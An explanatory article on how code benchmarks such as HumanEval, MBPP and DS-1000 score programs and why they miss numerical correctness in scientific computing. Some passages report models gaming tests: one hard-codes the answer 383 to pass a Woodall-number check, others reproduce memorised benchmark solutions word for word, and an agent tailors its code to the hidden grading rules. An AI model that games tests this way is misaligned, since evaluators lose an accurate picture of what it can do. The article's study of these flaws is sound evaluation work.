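# What code benchmarks such as HumanEval, MBPP, SWE-bench and DS-1000 measure, and what they leave out for scientific computing

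## How a code benchmark gives a score, and what makes a numerical program correct

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic procedure for grading the programs a language model writes. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare models and track their progress. Four of the best known are HumanEval and MBPP, which test whether a model can write short Python functions, DS-1000, which tests code that calls data science libraries, and SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing software projects. Scientists and engineers also need programs that solve the equations of physics numerically, for example to predict how air flows over a wing or how a beam bends. A model that does well on the four benchmarks may not be able to write such programs. Judging whether it can requires knowing how the benchmarks are scored and what makes a numerical program correct.

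### From a model's text to a score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, whose procedure is a good example of how the other benchmarks work. Each task starts with a prompt containing the opening line of a Python function, which fixes the function's name and inputs, and a short English description of what the function should do. One prompt asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and gives examples. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are in even positions and 1 is not. The model continues the text. The grading software cuts off the continuation where the function seems to end, for instance where a new definition begins, and uses the text before that point as the generated program.

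The software then runs this program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Generated programs are often wrong, and a wrong program can delete files or open network connections, so Chen and colleagues built their sandbox to protect the host machine and block outside traffic. Inside the sandbox, the software calls the function on chosen inputs and compares each output with the expected one. Each comparison is a test. The expected outputs usually come from the reference solution, the benchmark's own answer to the task. Hidden tests are tests that decide the score and that the model does not see while it works.

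A program passes a task only if it passes every test. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a program that passes seven out of eight tests scores the same as one that crashes immediately. The APPS paper, which introduced a larger collection of coding problems, also reported the share of individual tests passed, because models of the time did so poorly on the strict measure that its results were noisy. Chen and colleagues decided against giving partial credit in HumanEval. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. With one attempt per task, this score is called pass@1, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes.

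Early work on translating code between programming languages graded programs by comparing their text with a reference instead of running them. Some studies used BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many short word sequences two texts share, and others required an exact match. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) describes both measures as poorly correlated with whether the resulting function is correct. For example, if the reference returns a + b, a function that returns a − b differs by only one character but is wrong. If the reference calls Python's built-in sum, a function that adds up the list with a loop is also correct, even though the two share little text.

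Chen and colleagues checked this on their own model, Codex. They computed BLEU scores for the programs it wrote for HumanEval and plotted the scores of right and wrong programs separately for four randomly chosen tasks. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They also pointed out that human programmers judge code by tests, since software projects usually accept a change only once it passes them.

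### What tests get wrong

A test suite runs a program on a few inputs, and the program may fail on all the others. Suppose a model's program for the task above ignored positions and added up every odd number in the list. It would pass any test in which the odd numbers appeared only in even positions. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports that a project called EvalPlus found a similar problem in HumanEval, whose original test inputs let plausible but wrong programs pass. EvalPlus also found 18 defects in the expected answers, affecting 11% of the problems, and such defects can make a correct program fail. Wrong programs pass harder test suites too. LiveCodeBench takes its tasks from programming contests, whose tests are designed to catch wrong solutions, but *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that 6.5% of a sample of 101 programs that had passed were wrong.

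Tests can also reject a correct program, usually because they require something the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to change a diagram-drawing tool so that it reads the type annotations in Python code. The hidden tests begin by importing a function called get_annotation. That name does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check what the code does. OpenAI found tests that were too strict in this way in 35.5% of the 138 tasks it audited. It had picked those tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

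One audit measured both kinds of mistake. Datacurve, which has its own benchmark called DeepSWE, took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and had ten configurations of leading models attempt each task three times. A language model then judged independently whether each attempt had solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026), SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an interest in that comparison, and its judge can make mistakes too. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* supports the general picture, since engineers who reviewed suspicious SWE-Bench Pro tasks found some tests that checked too little and others that required details the prompt left open.

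Adding tests helps with only one of the two mistakes, accepting wrong programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) calls this asymmetry mechanical. An extra test can never let another wrong program through, but it can reject a correct one, for example when its input is so large that correct programs run out of time.

It is harder to decide how strict a test should be when the program is numerical. Computers round decimal numbers, and two sound methods for the same equation can give slightly different answers, so a test has to allow a tolerance, which is how far a result may be from the expected value and still count as correct. If the tolerance is too tight, a good program that uses a different method from the reference solution fails, and if it is too loose, a program with a real mistake may pass.

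### From a physical law to a program

A flame has heated one end of a metal rod, and an engineer wants to know how the temperature along the rod changes once the flame is gone.

She starts from physical laws. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones, faster where the temperature changes more steeply, and no heat appears or vanishes on the way. Written as mathematics, these laws become the heat equation,

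∂u/∂t = K ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the temperature at place x and time t, and K is a constant that depends on the metal. The left side is the rate at which the temperature at a point rises. The right side measures how the point compares with its immediate surroundings. A point that is colder than the average of its neighbours warms up, and a point that is hotter cools down.

This equation describes the temperature at infinitely many points and moments, and a computer can store only finitely many numbers. So the engineer marks a row of points along the rod, a distance Δx apart, and decides to follow them at moments Δt apart. Then she replaces the rates of change by differences between neighbouring values:

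[u(x, t+Δt) − u(x, t)] / Δt = K [u(x+Δx, t) − 2u(x, t) + u(x−Δx, t)] / Δx²

This step, called discretisation, replaces a continuous equation with a finite set of algebraic equations on a grid. The method shown here is among the simplest of many, and the University of Oklahoma course notes *Quantitative Properties of Finite Difference Schemes* use it as their main example.

The discrete equation contains only one unknown, the new temperature at x, so the program can go along the rod, compute each point's new temperature from the old temperatures of that point and its two neighbours, move the clock forward by Δt, and repeat. The two ends have only one neighbour each and need a separate rule, which depends on whether they are held at a fixed temperature or insulated. In other discretisations, the new temperatures all depend on one another, so the program must solve a system of equations at every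 step. This takes more work per step but often allows much longer steps.

The engineer then turns the algorithm into code, keeping her conventions for sign, units, index origin and ordering the same throughout. If she measures the rod in centimetres but takes K from a table that uses metres, the program will still run without an error. It outputs a number for each point at each moment, which she reads as the temperature of a real rod. With K in the wrong units, the output will still show a hot end cooling and a cold end warming, but at the wrong speed.

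### Consistency, stability, convergence

Numerical analysts call a discretisation consistent if its discrete equations approach the original equation as the grid gets finer. Lax and Richtmyer (1956) explained in *Survey of the Stability of Linear Finite Difference Equations* that this condition ensures the scheme approximates the equation under study and not some other one. The Oklahoma notes give an example of a scheme that can approximate the wrong equation, the Dufort–Frankel method, which is another discretisation of the heat equation. It is consistent if the time step shrinks faster than the spacing between points. If the two shrink in proportion, the discrete equations approach a different equation whose solutions include waves, so refining the grid brings the program closer to the solution of the wrong equation.

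A scheme is stable if small errors do not grow without bound as the computation proceeds. The simple scheme for the rod is stable only if the time step is short enough. The longest stable step is proportional to the square of the spacing between points, so halving the spacing cuts the limit to a quarter. With a step over the limit, each point overshoots its neighbours, the temperatures alternate between too hot and too cold, and the swings grow with every step. An engineer who refines her grid for a better answer but leaves the time step alone can therefore make a working program useless. Instability can occur even without rounding error. Lax and Richtmyer assumed exact arithmetic and still needed stability, because almost any starting temperatures contain some small component that an unstable scheme will amplify.

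The engineer ultimately wants convergence, meaning that the computed answer approaches the true one as the grid gets finer. The order of accuracy describes how fast this happens. With a second-order method, halving the grid spacing cuts the error to about a quarter.

Convergence is hard to establish directly because the true answer is usually unknown. The Lax equivalence theorem matters so much because it lets us establish convergence through stability instead. Lax and Richtmyer proved that a consistent linear discretisation of a linear, well-posed initial value problem converges if and only if it is stable. An initial value problem starts from a known state and follows it forward in time. It is linear if, roughly, adding two solutions gives another solution, and well-posed if it has exactly one solution and a small change in the starting data changes that solution only a little. The rod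 problem meets all these conditions.

Half of the theorem has a short proof, which Tekriwal, Duraisamy and Jeannin (2021), in *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes*, checked by computer for a general class of linear problems. Stability supplies a constant C, the same for every grid, such that

error in the answer ≤ C × error in the discrete equations

Consistency makes the error on the right go to zero as the grid gets finer, and the error on the left has to follow.

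Engineers use the Lax equivalence theorem as a guide for nonlinear problems, such as the equations of fluid flow, but its guarantee does not apply to them. The online notes *Lax Equivalence Theorem* describe results for nonlinear problems as limited. The theorem also does not cover coding mistakes, because it applies to the scheme the engineer wrote on paper, and a program with a wrong index implements a different scheme.

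### Conservation and verification

A program satisfies conservation if the computed total of a quantity that physics preserves, such as heat, mass or energy, changes only by what enters or leaves. In an insulated rod, the sum of the heat at all points should be the same at the end as at the beginning. A program can conserve heat and still be unstable. With properly insulated ends, the simple scheme keeps the total heat constant for any time step, even one so long that individual temperatures oscillate and grow without bound. The excess at one point cancels the shortfall at the next, so the program would pass a test that checked only the total.

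Verification is checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Whether those equations describe the real rod is a separate question, which engineers call validation. The classic way to verify a program is to pick a problem with a known exact solution, run the program on finer and finer grids, and measure how fast the error falls. If the method should be second order but the error only halves when the grid spacing halves, there is probably a mistake somewhere, even if every individual result looks reasonable. Where no exact solution exists, people often compare against a very fine run of the same program. This is weaker evidence because it shows only that the answers converge, and an inconsistent scheme can converge to a wrong answer.

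Verifying a program by grid refinement takes several runs, while an ordinary test checks the output of one. A benchmark could run a submitted program on four grids and measure the order of accuracy, or add up the heat to check that it is conserved. But someone would first have to set tasks for which such tests make sense, and then write the tests.

### The claim about the four benchmarks

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best-known benchmarks contain no such tasks. It presents a benchmark of programs for engineering mechanics, first released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. The paper says that HumanEval, MBPP, SWE-bench and DS-1000 "evaluate programming logic, tool use, or general software engineering skills", and that few benchmarks show whether models can produce "physics-grounded, numerically consistent programs". It also argues that a program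 that runs but gives an unstable, non-convergent or physically impossible result has no scientific value.

*SciML Agents*, a September 2025 paper by Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues, makes a similar criticism of existing code-generation datasets, saying that they reward correct algorithms and passed unit tests but do not capture whether the final solution is scientifically valid. Its main example is the choice of solver. Some equations are stiff, meaning that a simple step-by-step method becomes unstable on them unless its steps are tiny. A model that picks such a method may write clean code that runs but returns meaningless results.

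Both groups were presenting new benchmarks, so they had a reason to find a gap. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues discuss the four benchmarks in a single sentence, with citations but no look at individual tasks. Their complaint must be about the tasks and tests rather than grading by execution, because FEM-Bench itself runs each program, compares its output with a reference solution within a tolerance, and records a pass or a fail. The complaint is less obvious than it sounds, since DS-1000 includes problems on the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy, and SWE-bench takes some of its repairs from Astropy, a package that astronomers use.

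## Short Python functions in HumanEval and MBPP

Each problem in HumanEval and MBPP requires a model to write one short Python function. Both benchmarks appeared in the summer of 2021 and soon became common tests for models that write code. In April 2023, HumanEval was the most downloaded code-generation dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data.

### What the problems ask for

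HumanEval has 164 problems, each with a signature (the function's opening line), a docstring (the English description below it), a reference solution and a few tests. Chen and colleagues wrote all the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many existing problem sets. For example, more than ten public repositories contained answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

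Of three problems printed in the paper, the easiest is to add 1 to every number in a list, and a single attempt by Codex passed 90% of the time. The hardest is to write a function that reverses the effect of a given function, which rotates the letters of a string in groups of three. A single attempt at that problem passed 0.5% of the time.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is a set of 974 problems that Austin, Odena and colleagues collected for *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). For each problem, a crowdworker with a basic knowledge of Python wrote a short description (usually one sentence), a function that solves the problem, and three tests. The median function is five lines long. The team tagged a random sample of 100 problems by topic, some with more than one tag. Of these, 58 were mathematical, 43 involved processing lists, 19 involved processing strings and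 9 dealt with integer sequences.

Much of the difficulty is in reading the description carefully. In one HumanEval problem, the function must count the vowels in a word, with y counted only at the end. One of the examples, ACEDY, is in capitals. Chen and colleagues printed eight random answers from Codex, and all eight were wrong. None handled capital letters, and several counted every y. They also chained simple string operations in one docstring, such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character from the string". Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, although a programmer who can write two such steps can write ten. Austin and colleagues found that their models sometimes solved a more common problem that resembled the one in the prompt. One model, asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, returned the largest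 digit.

The problems in HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can read a specification and write code that uses loops, conditions, lists, strings and simple arithmetic. Their descriptions nearly always state what to compute, so the model only has to work out how to do it.

### One problem from each, from prompt to verdict

One HumanEval problem asks for a function called is_prime. The docstring is "Return true if a given number is prime, and false otherwise", followed by seven examples, including 101, which is prime, and 1, which is not. Among eight random answers from Codex, the most common tries every whole number from 2 to n − 1 and returns False if any of them divides n, and True otherwise. When n is 1, this program has no numbers to try, so it returns True and fails, even though the docstring includes this case as an example. Another answer contained only a note to write the function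 later. Three of the eight passed every test.

One of those three returns False for 1 and then tries the divisors as before. Given 0 or a negative number, it has no divisors to try and still returns True. HumanEval counts it as correct because no test for this problem uses 0 or a negative number.

MBPP's prompts also show the tests. One problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string, and the prompt lists the three tests that decide the score. Removing l from "hello" must give "heo", removing a from "abcda" must give "bcd", and removing P from "PHP" must give "H". The best model that Austin and colleagues tried wrote programs that delete every occurrence of the character. These programs passed because no test string contains the character more than twice. Austin and colleagues then wrote a harder test with the string "hellolloll",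 which should become "helollol". A program that deletes every l returns "heoo".

A model that can see the tests can write a program that passes them without solving the problem. One problem is to write a function that checks whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). Only one of the three tests uses a real Woodall number, 383, and the model passed with a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else. Such cases were rare. When the model saw one test instead of three, it solved only three fewer problems, which suggests that it mostly worked from the description.

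Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems to estimate how often the model's code passed the original tests but was wrong. The model had solved 33 of the problems under the original tests, and 29 of those still counted as solved under the harder ones, which suggests that about 12% of its successes were false.

Flaws in the problems also caused some failures. The researchers edited 426 of the problems by hand because some descriptions were vague ("count the number of squares in a rectangle") and some functions took their inputs in odd forms. On 100 problems compared before and after editing, the largest model's score rose from 63% to 79%. Because the model was the same, the gain came from clearer wording, corrected tests and some random variation.

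### Counting successes over many attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to generate k programs for each problem and check whether any pass, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues generated more programs than they needed, n = 200 per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

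pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of k in which nothing passes.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three pass. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of those picks contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

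A simpler formula gives results that are too low on average. Three out of ten programs passed, so each attempt has an estimated 0.7 chance of failing, and the chance that five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. The chance that at least one of the five passes is then 1 − 0.168 = 0.832. This is too low on average because the formula amounts to drawing the five programs with replacement, so the same failed program can appear more than once in a group.

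A small example shows the bias in the simpler formula. Suppose each attempt passes with probability 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 0.75, and only two programs are generated. Both fail with probability 0.25, one passes with probability 0.5, and both pass with probability 0.25. In these three cases the first formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75, while the simpler one gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages 0.625. The first formula is right on average for any n and k because every group of k programs is a set of k independent attempts. If each attempt passes with probability p, a whole group fails with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the average share of groups that fail is also (1 − p)ᵏ.

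Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3, the general language model it was developed from, solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% according to the Codex paper's abstract, or 72.3% according to its results table. On MBPP, the largest model tested by Austin and colleagues, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of the problems within 80 attempts, though only about one in six of its attempts passed.

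A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 programs is right. An MBPP user can run the tests to find out, but a HumanEval user does not have them, so Chen and colleagues also tried picking the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. With a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions, a single attempt solved 37.7% of the problems, this rule solved 44.5%, and a perfect choice among 100 programs would have solved 77.5%.

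### What more tests found

EvalPlus, the project that found faulty answers in HumanEval, also measured how many wrong programs pass the benchmark's tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, first had ChatGPT read each reference solution and suggest about 30 difficult inputs. Their software then altered these inputs at random, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more per problem. It ran each model's program and the reference solution on every input and compared the outputs. For 83 problems the researchers also specified which inputs were valid, for instance that n must be above zero, so that no program would fail on an input outside the intended task.

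The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem. Liu and colleagues put HumanEval's original average at 9.6, rather than the 7.7 that Chen and colleagues reported, because the tests for four problems run the program on about 100 random inputs.

The new tests caught an error in a ChatGPT program that was supposed to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. The program sorts the elements correctly, but its last step converts them to a set, a Python type that does not preserve order. On HumanEval's own inputs, the elements happen to come out in the right order anyway. When both lists are 6, 8, 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

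GPT-4, the strongest of the 26 models tested, fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+, and ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. About one in seven of GPT-4's passing programs was therefore wrong, close to the 12% that Austin and colleagues had estimated for MBPP using a different method. The models' ranking also changed. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, was two points behind ChatGPT on HumanEval but almost four points ahead on HumanEval+.

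Most of the 764 tests turned out to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also built a small version with 16 tests per problem. They chose tests that run different branches of the code, catch small bugs planted in the reference solution, or had already caught wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the small version, less than two points above its score on the full one. The tests that had caught other models' errors were the most useful.

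Generating tests this way requires a correct reference solution, and 18 of HumanEval's 164 were defective. Ten had wrong logic, five missed an edge case such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The reference solution for checking dates rejects a date if the month has 30 days `and` the day is below 1 `or` the day is above 30. Python applies `and` before `or`, so the function rejects the 31st of any month. HumanEval's original tests did not expose this error. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 reference solutions before generating tests, because tests with expected outputs from this function would have failed every correct program.

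The 2023 EvalPlus paper covered only HumanEval. EvalPlus later released MBPP+, which has many more tests per problem than MBPP but only 378 problems, compared with 500 in the usual MBPP test set. A lower score on MBPP+ therefore reflects both the different set of problems and the stricter tests.

### Scores in 2026, and what models remember

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when so many models score above 90% that it no longer separates the best ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of generated code, counts HumanEval and MBPP as saturated. It describes HumanEval+ as near its ceiling for the strongest models and says that HumanEval+ and MBPP+ now serve only to link new results to older work.

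Contamination makes the remaining differences hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues kept HumanEval out of Codex's training data by writing new problems, but once they published the problems, solutions could enter the training data of any later model. Austin and colleagues checked their own training data in 2021 and found little overlap with MBPP. Only 32 of its 974 problems had a reference solution with more than half of its lines in any one document.

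*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), a study from Xinxu AI and GAIR, tested four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one HumanEval problem, then let it keep writing after it finished its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved the problem and went on to write the next four problems in the benchmark, in order and word for word, with their reference solutions. None of this text was in its input, and it included the original's typo, "examble".

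The researchers counted a HumanEval problem as leaked only if a model reproduced both its full prompt and its full reference solution. They then recomputed each score with the leaked problems marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | HumanEval score | HumanEval score, leaked problems marked wrong | HumanEval+ score | MBPP score | MBPP+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4 | 67.8 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
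| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 88.7 | 82.6 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 74.9 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 98.8 | 25.8 | 84.6 | 77.4 | 72.2 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 84.8 | 92.6 | 81.8 |

The recomputed scores are lower bounds, because a model may well be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE may be able to write more than six of the 164 functions, but its perfect score is not evidence that it can. The two models with the highest HumanEval scores are the two that had memorised most of the benchmark, so a ranking by HumanEval would mainly reflect memorisation.

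ERNIE reproduced the prompts of 98.8% of HumanEval+ problems but only 6.1% of the problems in full, mostly because EvalPlus had rewritten the solutions. The 6.1% figure makes HumanEval+ look cleaner than it is, because a model that has memorized the 2021 solutions will still pass the benchmark wherever those solutions were right.

Kadam found indirect evidence of the same problem in finished models. He tested ten techniques meant to make code cleaner, faster or safer, such as having a model revise its program after an automatic check. On the two models that most often wrote correct code in one attempt, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ score, once by almost ten points. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique made a clear difference. This pattern would be expected if the models partly recalled their first answers to HumanEval+ and revision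 disturbed them, but scores near the maximum also have more room to fall than to rise.

### The numerical problems

Even if a model had never seen these problems, a score of 100% would be little evidence that it could do scientific computing. In MBPP, 58% of the problems are tagged as mathematical, including one on the volume of a sphere, which takes one line of code given the formula. Austin and colleagues list finding the nth hexagonal number among the advanced mathematics problems that their models got wrong.

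Some MBPP tests require floating-point numbers to be exactly equal, as Austin and colleagues found when they edited the problems. Because of rounding, the order of operations can change the last digit of a result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A test with no tolerance would accept a program that adds in one order and reject a program that adds in the other.

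The HumanEval problem closest to a numerical method is find_zero. The prompt supplies a function that evaluates a polynomial, and the model must write another that finds an x where the polynomial equals zero. The reference solution uses bisection. It starts with an interval where the polynomial has opposite signs at the two ends, so a zero must lie between them, and halves the interval until it is very short. The test generates 100 random polynomials and checks that each one's value at the returned x is within 0.0001 of zero.

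This test has the advantage of accepting any method that works. But it measures how nearly x satisfies the equation, not how close x is to the true answer, so the accuracy it requires of x depends on the polynomial and was not chosen by anyone. The coefficients are whole numbers from −10 to 10, so x³ − 3x² + 3x − 1 is a possible polynomial. It equals (x − 1)³, and its only real zero is at 1. At x = 1.04 its value is 0.04³ = 0.000064, so the test would accept an answer that is wrong by 4%. The examples in the docstring round to two decimal places, and 1.04 is wrong even by that standard. For a polynomial that crosses zero with a slope of a million, the same limit would require x to be correct to about ten decimal places.

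In the Lax equivalence theorem, stability links satisfying an equation to having the right answer, but the find_zero test has no comparable condition. The test also checks only the final number, so it would accept a program that reached 0.0001 on these 100 polynomials but could not get closer however long it ran.

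## Data science library calls in DS-1000

Of the four best-known code benchmarks, DS-1000 is the closest to scientific computing. It has 326 problems on the two Python libraries that scientists rely on most. Of these, 220 use NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers, and 106 use SciPy, which supplies routines for tasks such as integration, optimisation and statistics. HumanEval, by comparison, has one problem that comes close to a numerical method. The other DS-1000 problems use Pandas (tables), Matplotlib (plots), scikit-learn (machine learning), and TensorFlow and PyTorch (neural networks). The research institute Ai2 includes DS-1000 in AstaBench, a test suite that Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) presents as a measure of how well AI can do scientific research.

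### From 451 questions to 1,000 problems

Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) took the problems in *DS-1000* from StackOverflow. They kept questions with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer, drew a random pool of 4,500, and scored these for clarity, usefulness, difficulty and whether a test could check the answer. They excluded more than half of the original questions because the posters wanted an explanation. They also excluded questions about hardware and running time, and ended up with 451.

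A StackOverflow question often lacks the code needed to run an answer, so five of the researchers added it. They imported the libraries, created the variables that the question mentions, and specified the name of the variable that should hold the result. They took reference solutions from highly voted answers and corrected the wrong ones. For example, one user wanted all column names that contain a word such as "spike" but do not match it exactly, and the answer with the most votes ignored the second condition.

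The researchers expanded 451 problems to 1,000 by writing altered versions. In 152 of these they changed the wording or the surrounding code but not the solution, in 235 they changed the task without making it harder, and in 162 they made the task harder. At least three people who knew the library reviewed each problem. The grading code also had to reject programs known to be wrong, such as the original solution submitted for a problem whose task had changed. The work took about 1,200 hours.

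Libraries change, so Lai and colleagues fixed their versions, including SciPy at 1.7.3. A program that uses a SciPy function added in a later release therefore fails, even though it would work with an up-to-date SciPy.

### Deleting the diagonal of a sparse matrix

One SciPy problem concerns sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros. SciPy saves memory by storing only the other entries and their positions. The user wants to remove the diagonal of such a matrix and calls `setdiag(0)`, but SciPy keeps storing the diagonal entries as zeros. A 2 × 2 matrix of ones still holds four numbers instead of two. The user asks for a fix that does not convert the matrix to an ordinary, dense one and back.

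The prompt contains this question and a few lines of code that create the matrix, with a gap for the model to fill. The reference solution fills the gap with two calls, `setdiag(0)` and `eliminate_zeros()`.

The grading software runs the model's code on the 2 × 2 matrix and an empty one. It checks that the result has the right type, entries and number of stored elements. A program that only repeats the user's `setdiag(0)` gets the entries right but fails, because it stores four elements and the reference solution stores two.

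The software also searches the code for calls that produce a dense matrix, such as `toarray()`, and rejects any program that contains one. A program that converts the matrix to dense form and back fails even though its result is correct. The rule matters because a sparse matrix with a million rows and a million columns can fit easily in memory, while the dense version would take 8 terabytes. The output for a 2 × 2 matrix would not reveal this problem, so the software has to check the code itself.

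### Rounding, randomness and slow code

DS-1000 has an average of 1.6 tests per problem, based on examples in the original questions and cases the team added. Because an exact comparison can fail good programs, the researchers used their judgement to choose how to compare outputs for each problem. For tables, they often allow for rounding error. For plots, the software accepts an image identical to the reference solution's, and otherwise checks the features the problem asked for, such as the colour of the grid lines.

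Random output needs a statistical test. In one problem, the program must generate samples from a log-uniform distribution, in which the logarithms of the numbers are spread evenly. The test compares 10,000 of the program's samples between 1 and e (about 2.718) with 10,000 from the reference solution. For each value x, it finds the share of each set that lies below x. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and the program passes if this gap is at most 0.1.

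This limit is just strict enough to catch an obvious mistake, sampling uniformly between 1 and e. The share of samples below x should be ln x, but this mistake makes it (x − 1)/(e − 1). The gap is largest at x = e − 1, where it is 0.541 − 0.418 = 0.123. A program that drew log-uniform samples between 1 and 2.5 would have a gap of only about 0.084 and pass, although a twelfth of the samples should lie above 2.5. Two correct sets of this size almost never differ by more than 0.03, so the limit could have been much stricter without failing correct programs.

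Rules about the code itself, such as the ban on `toarray()`, apply to 19.4% of all problems, including 36.4% of NumPy problems and 17.9% of SciPy problems. Many forbid loops, because NumPy can add two long arrays in one compiled operation, much faster than a Python loop that gives the same numbers. These rules can reject correct programs for reasons missing from the prompt. For example, the log-uniform prompt has no speed requirement, but its grading code forbids `for` and `while`.

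A ban on loops also misses many slow programs. *DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured running time directly on 1,000 new problems from StackOverflow. In one Pandas example, two short programs find the running maximum within each group of a table. One calls the built-in operation on all the groups, and the other passes Pandas a small Python function to apply to each group. Neither contains a loop, but the second takes about ten times as long. Of the efficiency problems the paper found in code from leading commercial models, only 7.3% came from loops that should have been single array operations. The share was 29.6% for open models specialised in code. Using a numerical library well involves more than avoiding certain words, and *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) scores it separately.

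Lai and colleagues measured how often their grading was wrong. They took ten problems from each library, had Codex-002, a later version of Codex, write 40 programs per problem, and reviewed all 2,800 programs by hand. Of the programs that passed, 1.8% were wrong, and of those that failed, 0.5% were right. For 5.7% of the problems, at least one wrong program passed.

These error rates are far lower than the 12% of false successes that Austin and colleagues estimated for MBPP, even though MBPP has more tests per problem. The comparison is rough, because people reading code can miss errors that extra tests would expose. Still, it makes sense that few tests are enough for library calls. A test input is often a whole table or matrix, so one test compares many numbers at once, and a wrong call usually gives a wrong result on almost any input. But one or two small tests would probably not reveal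 an unstable numerical scheme, which can look fine on a coarse grid or over a short run.

### The numpy-100 experiment

The altered versions came from a small experiment on numpy-100, a set of 100 NumPy exercises that programmers had copied thousands of times on GitHub. Lai and colleagues had Codex-002 write ten programs for each of 20 exercises, and 72.5% of the programs were correct.

DS-1000 then altered the exercises by changing either the wording or surrounding code, or the task itself. One exercise asks for the index of the 100th element in an array of shape (6, 7, 8). A reworded version says "I need to find the index of the 100th element", and the answer stays the same. Another version asks for the 99th element, which is no harder for a person. Codex-002's score fell to 50.8% when the wording or surrounding code changed, and to 23.6% when the task changed. In 36% of cases with a changed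 task, it still gave the answer to the original.

The experiment is good evidence that Codex-002 had memorised answers, but it used only 20 exercises, and some of the answers that look memorised may be ordinary mistakes. For example, one exercise asks for the 99th element instead of the original's 100th. The original answer is `np.unravel_index(99, (6,7,8))` because Python counts from zero, so the right number for the 99th element is 98. A model that had never seen the original but forgot to count from zero would also write 99.

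The effect was much smaller on DS-1000, whose source questions had fewer copies online. Codex-002's score fell from 53.2% to 49.8% when the wording or surrounding code changed, and from 47.2% to 38.2% when the task changed. On problems rewritten to be harder, its score fell from 46.8% to 21.0% overall and from 58.1% to 13.8% on SciPy.

Altering the questions protects the benchmark against models that have memorised StackOverflow, but not against later models trained on the published DS-1000.

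### Scores from 2022 to 2026

Codex-002 had the best pass@1 score in 2022, 43.3%. It did best on Matplotlib (57.0%) and worst on Pandas (30.1%) and SciPy (34.8%). GPT-4o leads the project's DS1000 leaderboard with 59.9%, and the newest models listed are from 2024.

The current best scores come from agents, which are language models that run commands, read the results and revise their code. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) reports the AstaBench leaderboard for DS-1000 as of 20 November 2026. Borthwick's agent leads with 87.3%. It has models from three companies each write a program, runs the programs, and accepts a result if most of them agree on it. If they disagree, it requests more programs or has another model judge. A much simpler agent scored 84.9% using only Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one using GPT-5-Mini scored 71.0%. Borthwick's agent also rewrites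 loops as array operations because the hidden rules sometimes require it, so some of its score comes from having learned how the benchmark grades.

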